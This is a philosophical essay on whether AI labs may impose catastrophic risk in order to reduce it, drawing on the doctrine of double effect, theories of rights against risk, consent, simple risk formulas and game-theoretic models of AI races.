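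Discounting also requires a probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson points out that experts are fallible, so we may still face uncertainty even when they state an exact probability. The standard method of multiplying outcomes by their probabilities may also give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes, such as human extinction, and may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar says that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, have been slow to address risk, no doubt because the usual tools look like consequentialist reasoning.

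### When the good outcome excludes the bad one

The tactical bomber's raid both destroys the factory and kills the neighbours. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke noted in 1998 that people also apply the distinction between intended and foreseen effects where the two effects are "incompatible outcomes". In her example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent throws a child out of a burning building to save its life, foreseeing that the fall might kill it. The outcomes are incompatible because the rescue fails if the child dies. Life-saving surgery that may kill the patient has the same structure.

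When someone imposes a risk of some harm in order to lower the risk of that same harm, the doctrine's rule against using harm as a means is very easy to satisfy. A child's death cannot be a parent's way of saving the child, and human extinction cannot be a lab's way of preventing human extinction, so even a reckless lab satisfies the rule.

The lesser harms a lab causes are more like the harms the bomber causes. The lab's work might help avert a catastrophe while thieves use its models to empty people's bank accounts, and averting the catastrophe would not cancel those losses. So a defence of the lab has to cover both kinds of harm, and the comparison with the burning building helps only with catastrophe.

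The leaders' stated aim of lowering the risk is a further complication, because nobody wants a lower risk for its own sake. Lowering it is really a means to survival. Suppose a surgeon cuts a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20% and he dies anyway. She lowered his risk, but she wanted him to live. A lab could likewise lower the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe could still happen.

### McIntyre's objection

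Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect, argues that the doctrine cannot explain why risky rescues are permissible. Her argument about surgery runs as follows:

1. A patient will certainly die without an operation, and the operation itself may kill him.
2. Defenders of the doctrine say the surgeon may operate because she foresees that he might die but does not intend it.
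3. Intending someone's death is different from intending to impose a risk of death on him, and step 2 rules out only the first.
4. The surgeon chooses the operation because its risk is lower than the risk from the illness. Putting the patient under this lower risk is her means of saving him.
5. So she intends to impose a risk of death.
6. The operation is permissible all the same, and since the risk is a means and not a side effect, the doctrine cannot be what makes it permissible.

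McIntyre suspects that "foreseen but not intended" sounds convincing here because it contrasts the surgeon with someone who kills out of malice or callousness. That contrast is real, but it has nothing to do with the difference between side effects and means.

A defender can dispute step 4. The surgeon needs to remove the tumour, and she would be delighted if the operation carried no risk. The risk is therefore a side effect of the cutting by both the failure test and the removal test. She chose the operation because its risk was low, but that does not make the risk her means, just as someone who picks a flight because it is cheap does not use the fare as a means of travelling. This seems a good answer on the traditional version of the doctrine.

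It does not help on Quinn's version, where the harm need not be useful to the agent. The surgeon deliberately involves the patient in an operation, and if the patient dies, the operation killed him. McIntyre concludes that this is direct agency, and permissible. Quinn could agree, because he thinks direct agency is worse only where the act would otherwise violate someone's rights, and a patient who has agreed to an operation has no such complaint. But then the patient's benefit and consent justify the operation, and neither is among Mangan's four conditions.

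*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), by the philosopher Martin Smith, supports McIntyre from the opposite direction. Smith compares making toast, which has a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, with playing Russian roulette on the neighbour using one of a huge number of revolvers, only one of which is loaded. With enough revolvers, the two risks are equal. David McCarthy had proposed that the roulette is wrong because the player intends the risk, while the person making toast only foresees it. In response, Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he plays this game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, yet playing is hardly better than it would be if he had wanted to endanger her.

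The benefit and the probability of death are the same in both cases, so neither proportion nor intention seems to explain the difference. Smith doubts that the man with the revolver uses the risk as a means, because he uses the revolver much as he would have used the toaster, and in both cases the risk merely comes with the object. Together with McIntyre's surgeon, the example suggests that we can't tell whether a lab may impose a risk by asking whether it intends that risk.

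### Surgeon, parent and lab

McIntyre's objection applies fairly directly to labs. If a surgeon who operates to lower a patient's total risk intends to impose the smaller risk of the operation, then a lab that builds dangerous AI to lower total risk also intends to impose the risk of building it. The lab then cannot defend itself by calling that risk a side effect, and it needs whatever justification the surgeon or the parent has.

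| | Surgeon | Parent | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | The patient | The child | Everyone, including the lab's own staff |
| What did they face otherwise? | Certain death from the illness | Certain death in the fire | The abstention baseline, which nobody knows |
| Who consented? | The patient, if conscious | Nobody, though the parent may speak for the child | Hardly anyone outside the lab |
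| Who decides? | The patient, on the surgeon's advice | The parent | The lab's leaders, within the law |

The lab fares worst on every row, though the differences are not equally serious. The fact that everyone bears the risk counts partly in the lab's favour, since this includes its leaders. In another of McIntyre's examples, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. The lab's leaders also risk their own lives, but they risk everyone else's too and may grow rich in the meantime.

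The second row is more damaging to the comparison with surgery. A surgeon has a diagnosis and a record of earlier operations, and removing a tumour removes the danger it posed. A lab's model adds a new danger while leaving the rivals' models in place, so the total danger falls only if rivals or governments change what they do in response. A closer medical comparison would be a doctor who releases a mild virus into a city because she thinks, perhaps correctly, that it will protect people from a deadlier one that others are about to release.

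The parent who throws a child out of a burning building is the lab's best comparison on consent, because the child has not agreed to the risk. But the parent has authority over the child and only seconds to act. If the parent also threw out the neighbours' children while the neighbours stood there objecting, we would want to know how certain it was that there was a fire and whether anyone had tried the stairs.

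In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", not to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the people now alive. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström traces this conclusion to the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies.

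If this argument works, it would justify building superintelligence even in a world with only one lab, so it differs from the labs' claim that they must build because others will. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, and in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that an overall judgment would need to include other important factors. One of these is that ageing kills people one at a time without ending humanity, whereas a failed operation on everyone would end it. Patients also differ in the risks they should take. An eighty-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept odds that a healthy child's parents would refuse, but both patients would have to undergo the same operation.

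### Whether the act is permissible in itself

Mangan's first condition is that the action be good or indifferent in itself. Whether building frontier models meets this condition depends on how we describe the action. "Running computer chips" describes something harmless, but it is as incomplete a description of building a frontier model as "he bent his finger" is of pulling a trigger.

Smith begins with a case of Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. Nothing bad has happened to him, yet if he knew, he would think that the man had violated his rights, and a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop it. So endangering someone can be wrong in itself, even when no harm follows.

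Imposing a risk in order to lower another cannot always be wrong, because surgery does exactly that. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a case in which most people would refuse the risk. A passenger is in a taxi with his two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether they should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them, and the passenger declines.

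In August 2025, when Sam Altman of OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-5, Häggström identified three differences between Altman's position and the driver's. First, the passenger knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Second, the possible benefits and harms of AI are both far larger, with eight billion lives at risk. Third, the driver asked the passenger, while Altman had not asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this doesn't settle whether the release was right, just as the empty chamber doesn't settle whether the man with the revolver did wrong.

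The labs' case rests on the danger of waiting, but the taxi's passengers are perfectly safe if the driver waits. To match the labs' argument, the example would need something dangerous behind the taxi, such as a lorry with failed brakes. The passengers might then want the driver to jump, but he would still have to be right about the lorry, and he should ask them first if there was time.

Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto, which is difficult to extend to eight billion people. Häggström, following Hansson, argues that giving everyone a veto over every project that affects them would amount to a ban on projects that affect many people. Hansson thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Railways and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to them. Häggström concludes that medicine's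 version of informed consent does not suit engineering on this scale.

He thinks the companies need the collective consent of the population before going ahead. That would take elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither. This demand is more reasonable than a universal veto, but it leaves unclear whose election would count. Voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere, and no electorate includes everyone a catastrophe would kill.

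A lab might appeal instead to the consent people would give if they understood the situation. Doctors rely on something like this when they operate on an unconscious patient who needs help at once. But the public can be asked, and a doctor may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the refusal is foolish.

### Staking humanity's existence

Häggström knows of one earlier decision to risk all life on Earth, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but ended their report by saying that further work was highly desirable. The people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

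The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that no one may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. He based this on a duty to ensure that there will be human beings in the future, not on the rights of people now alive. He thought that humanity has no right to end its own existence, even if an individual may have a right to end his own life. Jonas's objection would therefore remain even if the world's people freely voted to take the risk, whereas Häggström's would disappear.

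If Jonas is right, an act that gambles with human existence fails the first condition, so we don't need to consider proportionality. The labs' defenders have a strong reply: humanity's existence is already at stake. If other developers are going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful lab does not introduce the risk. An act that lowers everyone's risk is also in everyone's interest. It would be strange to forbid it for the sake of the people it protects, or of future people it makes more likely to exist.

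Jonas left some room for such a reply. He accepted that a statesman may stake his nation's whole future to avert the worst, though not merely to make things better. A lab could claim a similar exception for staking humanity's future to prevent a less careful developer from causing a catastrophe. The exception would not cover the medical and economic benefits that Dario Amodei expects from AI, because they are improvements, so he could not use them to make up for any shortfall in safety.

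The reply that the lab acts in everyone's interest depends entirely on whether the lab does lower the risk. The lab makes that judgment itself and has a financial interest in answering yes. Several labs might each sincerely believe that their presence makes the world safer, yet together produce a faster and more dangerous race. Even a correct judgment would not give the lab authority over other people, just as a correct diagnosis does not give a surgeon authority over a patient who refuses treatment. But the lab's defenders can fairly answer that its rivals have no authority either, and that refusing to act also leaves people with a risk they never chose.

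### Rights against risk

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum describes a dilemma for anyone who believes in moral prohibitions. If any risk of breaking a prohibition makes an act wrong, then almost every act is wrong, since almost everything carries some risk, but if only certainty counts, almost every act is allowed. The obvious compromise is a threshold, which gives people a right against risks above a certain level. People dispute where the threshold should be for AI, and some doubt that any threshold could work.

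Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem in 2006 for rules that set a threshold of acceptable risk. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be innocent, in the sense that he isn't doing it on purpose. Suppose that a marksman may shoot only if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is nearly 8%, so apparently the marksman may not shoot both.

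A lab that kept each release just below a threshold would be in the marksman's position. Häggström likewise warns that AI risks accumulate across successive models and across companies. The threshold would have to apply to the whole programme, though it is hard to separate one lab's programme from the industry's.

Some defenders of thresholds reply that rights belong to individuals, so what counts is the risk to each person, not the total risk. Tenenbaum answers by imagining a virus in his car. If he drives to the shop for running shoes, the virus will escape and spread around the world until it reaches the one person who is not immune. Each person's chance of dying is about one in seven billion, but someone is almost certain to die, and it would plainly be wrong for him to drive. The case suggests that the reply can't justify a lab in imposing the risk of misuse, even though misuse will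 harm only a few unknown people out of a huge number. The reply also doesn't help with extinction, which would kill everyone together, because each person's risk is then as large as the total.

Tenenbaum proposes that we stop treating risk as a fraction of harm. On his view, endangering someone is a different kind of act from killing them, and is permissible only to secure a very significant good. A driver may chase a murderer at high speed, for example, but may not do so to get an apology from another driver. A looser rule covers trivial risks. Whether an act counts as endangering does not depend solely on the probability of harm. Tenenbaum says he is a bad driver and a much worse shot, so a passenger in his car might be in more danger than someone he fired at from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering.

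On this view, building a system that nobody knows how to control would count as endangering everyone. Preventing a worse catastrophe is surely a significant enough good to permit that, if the lab does prevent it by building the system, but making a useful product probably is not.

Tenenbaum also suggests that higher stakes might undermine what a person knows, though he leaves open whether they do. In his example, a llama's owner charges children to pet it and assures a girl's parents that it does not spit. He then learns that she has an allergy and that llama spit would leave her in agony for life. His evidence about the llama has not changed, but Tenenbaum finds it natural to judge both that he should not let her pet it and that he no longer knows it will not spit. Similarly, tests that would entitle a lab to say it knows a model will not insult its users might not entitle it to say it knows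 the model will not escape.

Smith keeps the idea of a threshold but measures risk differently. In his view a risk is high if the harm would need no special explanation. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, her death would need one, such as a faulty wire or a gas leak. If she died in a game of Russian roulette, her death would not need one, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in one of them. Smith thinks that people have a right against risks of this second sort. His tentative reason is that an agent is less responsible for harm that comes about only through outside interference.

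A catastrophe caused by one of today's better-tested models might well need explaining, but one caused by a superintelligence that its builders had no plan to align would not. Building such a system would violate the right Smith describes, even if the builders thought a catastrophe improbable. But any rival who built one first would also violate that right, and Smith's account leaves open whether a lab may infringe people's rights to stop someone else from infringing them more.

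Lazar is more interested in what taking a risk reveals about the person who takes it. In *Risky Killing* (2017), he describes a demolition worker who blows up a building for a commercial client and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there. In another, she heard a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 80%. Most philosophers would say that she is more to blame in the second version but that what she did to the man was equally bad. Lazar thinks she wronged him more in the second, partly because she made his safety depend more on luck, and partly because of what her choice showed about her values. By going ahead at 80%, she showed that avoiding an innocent person's death was worth at most 1.25 times the value of the job to her, whereas at 1% it might have been worth up to 100 times the value of the job.

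For Lazar, the probability that matters is the one the agent sincerely and sanely believes. This is awkward for safety-focused labs. If two companies took the same risk for the same reasons, and it killed people, the one whose leaders thought a catastrophe likely would have wronged the victims more than the one whose leaders honestly thought it nearly impossible. But the leaders of safety-focused labs say their reasons are different from those of the demolition worker, who acted for money. They claim to be protecting the same people they endanger.

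Lazar considers a similar case, in which a building will collapse onto a school and kill scores of children unless a worker destroys it at once. He thinks she may destroy it even if she knows that a man is inside. The man still has a complaint, though the children's lives outweigh it, and a riskier act needs a stronger reason. Lazar treats driving differently because everyone would agree to small risks that people impose on one another more or less equally, provided drivers take care. A careful driver therefore shows no disrespect. But he says that this reasoning does not extend to large risks of killing people. A lab therefore cannot present the risk of catastrophe as an ordinary hazard of living among other people.

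Contractualists, who judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, are the most likely to side with the labs. Some of them assess each person's complaint before anyone knows the outcome. At that stage, nobody has much of a complaint against a lab that lowers everyone's chance of dying. But if the lab's own model then causes the catastrophe, the victims could complain that this lab killed them, even if another might have done so otherwise. James Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, examines both standpoints. He also considers a principle based on the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent actually intends. A lab could pass that test only if someone whose sole aim was to keep people safe might have acted as it did. That would be easier to believe of a lab that tested its models thoroughly than of one that cut the tests short to beat a rival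 to market.

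## How to weigh the risk added against the risk removed

The proportionality condition is difficult to apply when the good and the harm are different kinds of thing, such as the destruction of an arms factory and the deaths of people living nearby. A safety-focused lab adds some risk of catastrophe and removes some, so its critics and defenders can at least compare the two amounts directly.

### A formula for the total risk

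Suppose that one AI system will be decisive, meaning that it will be the first one powerful enough either to cause a catastrophe or to end the danger of one. Five quantities then determine whether participation (building frontier models in order to reduce risk) has the effect the lab wants:

- *p* is the chance that the lab builds the decisive system.
- *L* is the chance of catastrophe if the lab builds it. This already includes any corners the lab cuts because it has rivals.
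- *R* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds it and the lab had abstained.
- *a* is the rise in the rivals' risk because they have to compete with the lab.
- *b* is the fall in the rivals' risk because they copy the lab's safety practices.

If the lab abstains, a rival builds the system and the risk is *R*, which is the abstention baseline. If the lab participates, the risk is:

*pL* + (1 − *p*)(*R* + *a* − *b*)

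Participation lowers the risk only if this comes to less than *R*, which simplifies to:

*p*(*R* − *L*) > (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

The left side is the benefit of sometimes replacing a rival's system with a safer one. The right side is the harm the lab does by influencing rivals who win anyway, which becomes a benefit if *b* is larger than *a*.

In an example with invented numbers, the lab has a 30% chance of building the decisive system. Its system would carry a 15% risk, and a rival's would carry a 20% risk. Competition adds two percentage points to the rivals' risk, and copying removes one. The total is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.192, so the lab has lowered the risk from 20% to 19.2%. But if competition adds four points, the total is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.206, and the lab has raised the risk even though its own system is safer than any rival's.

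| Quantity | Value in the example | Participation stops lowering the risk if, with the others fixed, it is |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 30% | below 16.7% |
| *L* | 15% | above 17.7% |
| *R* | 20% | below 17.3% |
| *a* | 2 points | above 3.1 points |
| *b* | 1 point | slightly below zero |

A modest error in any of the first four values could change the result. The race to the top matters little, because the risk would still be 19.9% if rivals copied nothing. Most of the benefit comes from the chance that the lab builds the decisive system itself. A lab with no chance of doing that could lower the risk only through its influence, and only if *b* were larger than *a*.

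### Gross and net risk

In both versions of the example, the lab's own system carries a 4.5% chance of catastrophe (30% of 15%). A consequentialist looks only at the net change in risk, which is a fall of 0.8 percentage points in one version and a rise of 0.6 in the other. Defenders of double effect have a reason to look at the full 4.5%, because Mangan's fourth condition compares a good effect with a bad one, and the bad effect is whatever the agent's own action causes.

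When competition adds two points, the lab adds 5.9 points of risk in total, 4.5 through its own system and 1.4 through its rivals' haste. It removes 6.7 points, six by sometimes replacing a rival and 0.7 by having its practices copied, which is only about 1.14 times as much as it adds. A commander who killed 59 bystanders to save 67 other people would struggle to persuade anyone that he had a "proportionately grave reason".

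The best argument for using the net figure is that the commander kills some people to save others, whereas extinction would kill the same people whoever caused it. A patient with a 20% chance of dying might sensibly choose an operation that left her with a 19.2% chance, and it would be odd for her to refuse just because most of the remaining danger came from the surgeon. The argument is convincing for extinction but weaker for catastrophes that some people would survive, since different AI systems might kill different people.

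But relying on the net figure can also justify too much. If rivals' systems carried a 90% risk of killing everyone, a lab could justify building one that carried 85%. The more reckless its rivals were, the more danger the lab could justify creating.

Several labs can also reason this way at once. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. A catastrophe would cost each player the same amount, whichever of them caused it. Each player risks that loss even if it waits, because the other will deploy. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so a worse catastrophe would not deter either of them. Tan calls this a "suicide region", in which both players are willing to deploy although each expects to lose by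 it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When the number of companies exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

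### Cataldo's five dimensions

Catholic moralists have long thought that proportion involves more than the size of the two effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo finds five factors in the tradition: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is.

A lab's defenders can appeal to certainty, since in the example its own system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They can also appeal to dependence, since if a rival would have built something more dangerous, whether a catastrophe happens depends rather little on the lab's decision. That is a reason to care about the net change in risk.

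Its critics can appeal to the other three. Few effects are worse than extinction. Closeness is a reason to care about the gross figure, because a catastrophe caused by the lab's own system would be much closer to the lab's actions than one caused by a rival rushing to keep up. And a company that exists to reduce the risks of AI has an unusually strong obligation to prevent them.

So the list contains a reason for each way of counting, but no weights for those reasons. According to the encyclopedia, critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre make a similar complaint about the proportionality condition in general, which they find too vague. They argue that once someone states the specific principle that explains why a particular harm is acceptable, the condition adds nothing to the explanation. The formula is more exact than the condition, but no one can use it to determine whether a reduction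 of 0.8 points is enough.

Someone who thinks some harms count for more than others can apply a multiplier to the weightier ones before adding up the risks. Quinn's version of the doctrine gives extra weight to harm that comes from deliberately involving people, but most of the 5.9 points of added risk are side effects. A critic could argue, though, that a lab which leads the race on purpose is also using its rivals' haste. If the 1.4 points from that haste counted for more than about 1.6 times their size, the added risk would outweigh the risk removed. If all the harm one causes counted for more than harm one prevents, a multiplier of just 1.14 would be enough to condemn the lab, because its advantage is so narrow.

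### Abstaining from the start and stopping now

The abstention baseline also depends on when the lab abstains. In the version where competition adds four points, the risk would be 20% if the lab had never built frontier models, and with the lab it is 20.6%, so starting was a mistake. But by the time the lab considers leaving, its rivals have already sped up and copied its practices. If they carry on as they are after it leaves, the risk would be 23%, so the lab shouldn't stop now.

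People who create a danger should stay and help reduce it, but they can't use that danger to justify their original decision to get involved. A lab may make this mistake if it compares its presence with a world it has just left. The 23% estimate also assumes, pessimistically, that rivals wouldn't relax after the lab left. If they relaxed immediately, leaving would bring the risk back towards 20%.

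In March 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, reported that friends had asked how he could defend the company's existence. They thought it had teamed up with Microsoft to "bait Google into an AI capabilities race". If they were right, OpenAI had helped create the risk from Google that it might cite as a reason to continue.

Rivals might also stop if the lab did. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms in such a race. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm in the model prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. For those firms, the baseline in which one lab leaves and the others continue is only one possibility. The necessity condition covers whether a lab could bring about a general halt, but a lab that never considers this will overstate *R*.

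### Models of the race

The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed numbers, though they depend on how rivals react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them, so when *e* is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

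The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses precautions of *μ*/*en*, up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams cause a disaster half the time and five teams cause one 80% of the time. Halving the enmity, *e*, cuts these figures to zero and 60%. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. If *μ* and *e* are again 1, two teams that each know their own capability cause a disaster 67% of the time.

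Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

All the teams in this model have the same motives, so none of them is a safety-focused lab, but one can be added. If a third team that always takes full precautions joins the two teams that know nothing about capabilities and cause a disaster half the time, it wins less than 4% of the time, because precautions lower its score. The other two respond to the added competition by cutting their precautions from 0.50 to 0.48. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 49.9%. If the third team instead sets its precautions at 0.8, still far above its rivals' level, the risk rises to about 51%.

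An ordinary third team would have raised the risk to 67%, so care makes a large difference. But adding a careful team is barely better than having no third team, because it seldom wins and its rivals' response cancels nearly all the benefit. The calculation leaves out the possibility that rivals copy the careful team's safety practices, so it understates the case for a lab whose main hope is to start a race to the top.

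In newer models, a careful developer can influence the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and adding firms makes each of them spend more on speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In the formula, *a* would be negative, and participation could lower the risk even if rivals copied nothing. But the firm's commitment has to be believable, and a lab that promises caution while trying to stay in the lead may not convince anyone.

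*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging about what one lab can do. Its model covers a "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. In a scenario with three racing labs, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule set the pace for all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

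With two racing labs the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. These figures show how much competition could matter, but they are not forecasts, since Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs are also identical, so adding one shows the effect of an ordinary entrant. When a single lab holds back, its rivals may slow down a little or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving lab keeps. If it holds back a lot, they slow down, but only partway, so the lab achieves much less than a common rule would.

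One lab's effect also depends on how dangerous the race already is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms with equal capabilities pause if they are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if they are far ahead. When they are far ahead, each further step adds less danger than the one before. A lab that joined such a race late could truthfully say that it had added very little danger, because the race was already so dangerous.

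Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that competition can also produce too little entry, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. If so, a lab that goes first gives others information that makes them safer, which would count towards *b*.

### The doomed rock climber

The formula assumes that copying safety practices is good. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it might be bad. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she is given it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

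Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" argues that if its four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. It defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It compares safety measures to a climber's chalk, which lets the climber get higher before falling and so makes the fall worse. For a safety-focused lab, the chalk would be the practices it passes on to rivals, which could let their AI become more powerful before it fails.

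Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, but safety depends on fallible people and requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grew equally, a brief imbalance could be disastrous, and a later one would be worse.

Others accept that a failure will occur but hope to limit the damage, as a net under the cliff would. The authors think this approach faces the same difficulties, but they concede that some measures could both help the climber go higher and let her slow her fall. Handles fixed to the rock would do this, and might well be a good idea.

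A third group says that the argument accounts for only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. If we save it, the first attack will be on the town, which is larger, but of course we should still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that AI may be different because an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

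This reply exposes a weakness in their argument, because an industry may carry on after an accident, whereas a climber with a broken ankle stops climbing. Tan argues that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to end civilisation, will not stop the race, because the prize for winning remains. If that is right, withholding safety measures would lead to the small disaster and then the large one.

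Gan's model can also test whether better safety leads labs to take more risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, racing labs speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%. The added speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement, but the labs still end up safer. The model covers only the chance of a catastrophe, not its size, so it addresses only part of the argument.

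*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a more modest danger that seems more likely to affect real labs. Better alignment can push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. For example, a company might shelve a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster but release it once its researchers cut the chance to 1%. Guest and colleagues suggest giving regulators the power to block such releases. They think alignment work is very beneficial overall when combined with remedies of this kind.

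### The Faust parameter

Someone who accepts the net comparison may still want to limit how much risk anyone creates. Aaronson's February 2023 post *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

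Häggström warns against applying the 2% figure to one model at a time. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or 49.3%. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

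This calculation assumes that the models' risks are independent. If the danger came from a flaw that either all the models had or none did, surviving the early releases would be good evidence that the later ones were safe too. But later models are more capable, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this evidence.

Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the present risk, which he put in double-digit percentages in August 2025. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of multiplying very small chances by very large losses.

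Aaronson's 2% is the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, so it suits a choice between taking a risk and staying safe. A lab that believes its rivals will build AI anyway doesn't think it has a safe option. In the example, a limit of 2% would forbid the lab's 4.5% risk and leave everyone with the 20% risk from its rivals. That is a good reason to apply the limit to humanity's total risk, where governments could enforce it, rather than ignore it. If the total is ten times what people would accept, a lab that reduces it by 0.8 percentage points still leaves it far above the acceptable level.

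### Whose estimates count

A lab that decides to build relies on its own judgment of all five quantities, and it is most likely to overestimate *R* − *L*, the difference between its rivals' carelessness and its own. Tan calls one consequence the "Saviour's Trap". When a player thinks its AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it gains an extra reason to deploy first, equal to the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the supposed difference in safety. The players who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals to build safely therefore have the strongest incentive to race.

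A lab does harm if it is wrong about how much safer its system is than its rivals'. Suppose the lab in the example believes that its system would carry a 15% risk, but the true figure is 20%, the same as for its rivals. The total risk is then 20.7%, so the lab has increased the risk it believed it was reducing.

Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom and colleagues described in 2016. When several groups can each take a risky step alone, the group that most overestimates the benefits is likely to take it, even if the others have good reasons for holding back. Suppose ten groups of researchers consider founding a careful lab, and only the two most confident go ahead. Their confidence is weak evidence that they will lower the risk, because the most confident groups would tend to go ahead whether or not they were right.

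Outsiders have biases too, and they usually know less about the models. Expert estimates are also imprecise. Häggström notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, a range several times wider than the errors that would reverse the result in the example. Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. A company that asks to endanger everyone can reasonably be held to a higher standard than one that declines to, although a lab's defenders may object that nobody has to prove that abstaining is safe.

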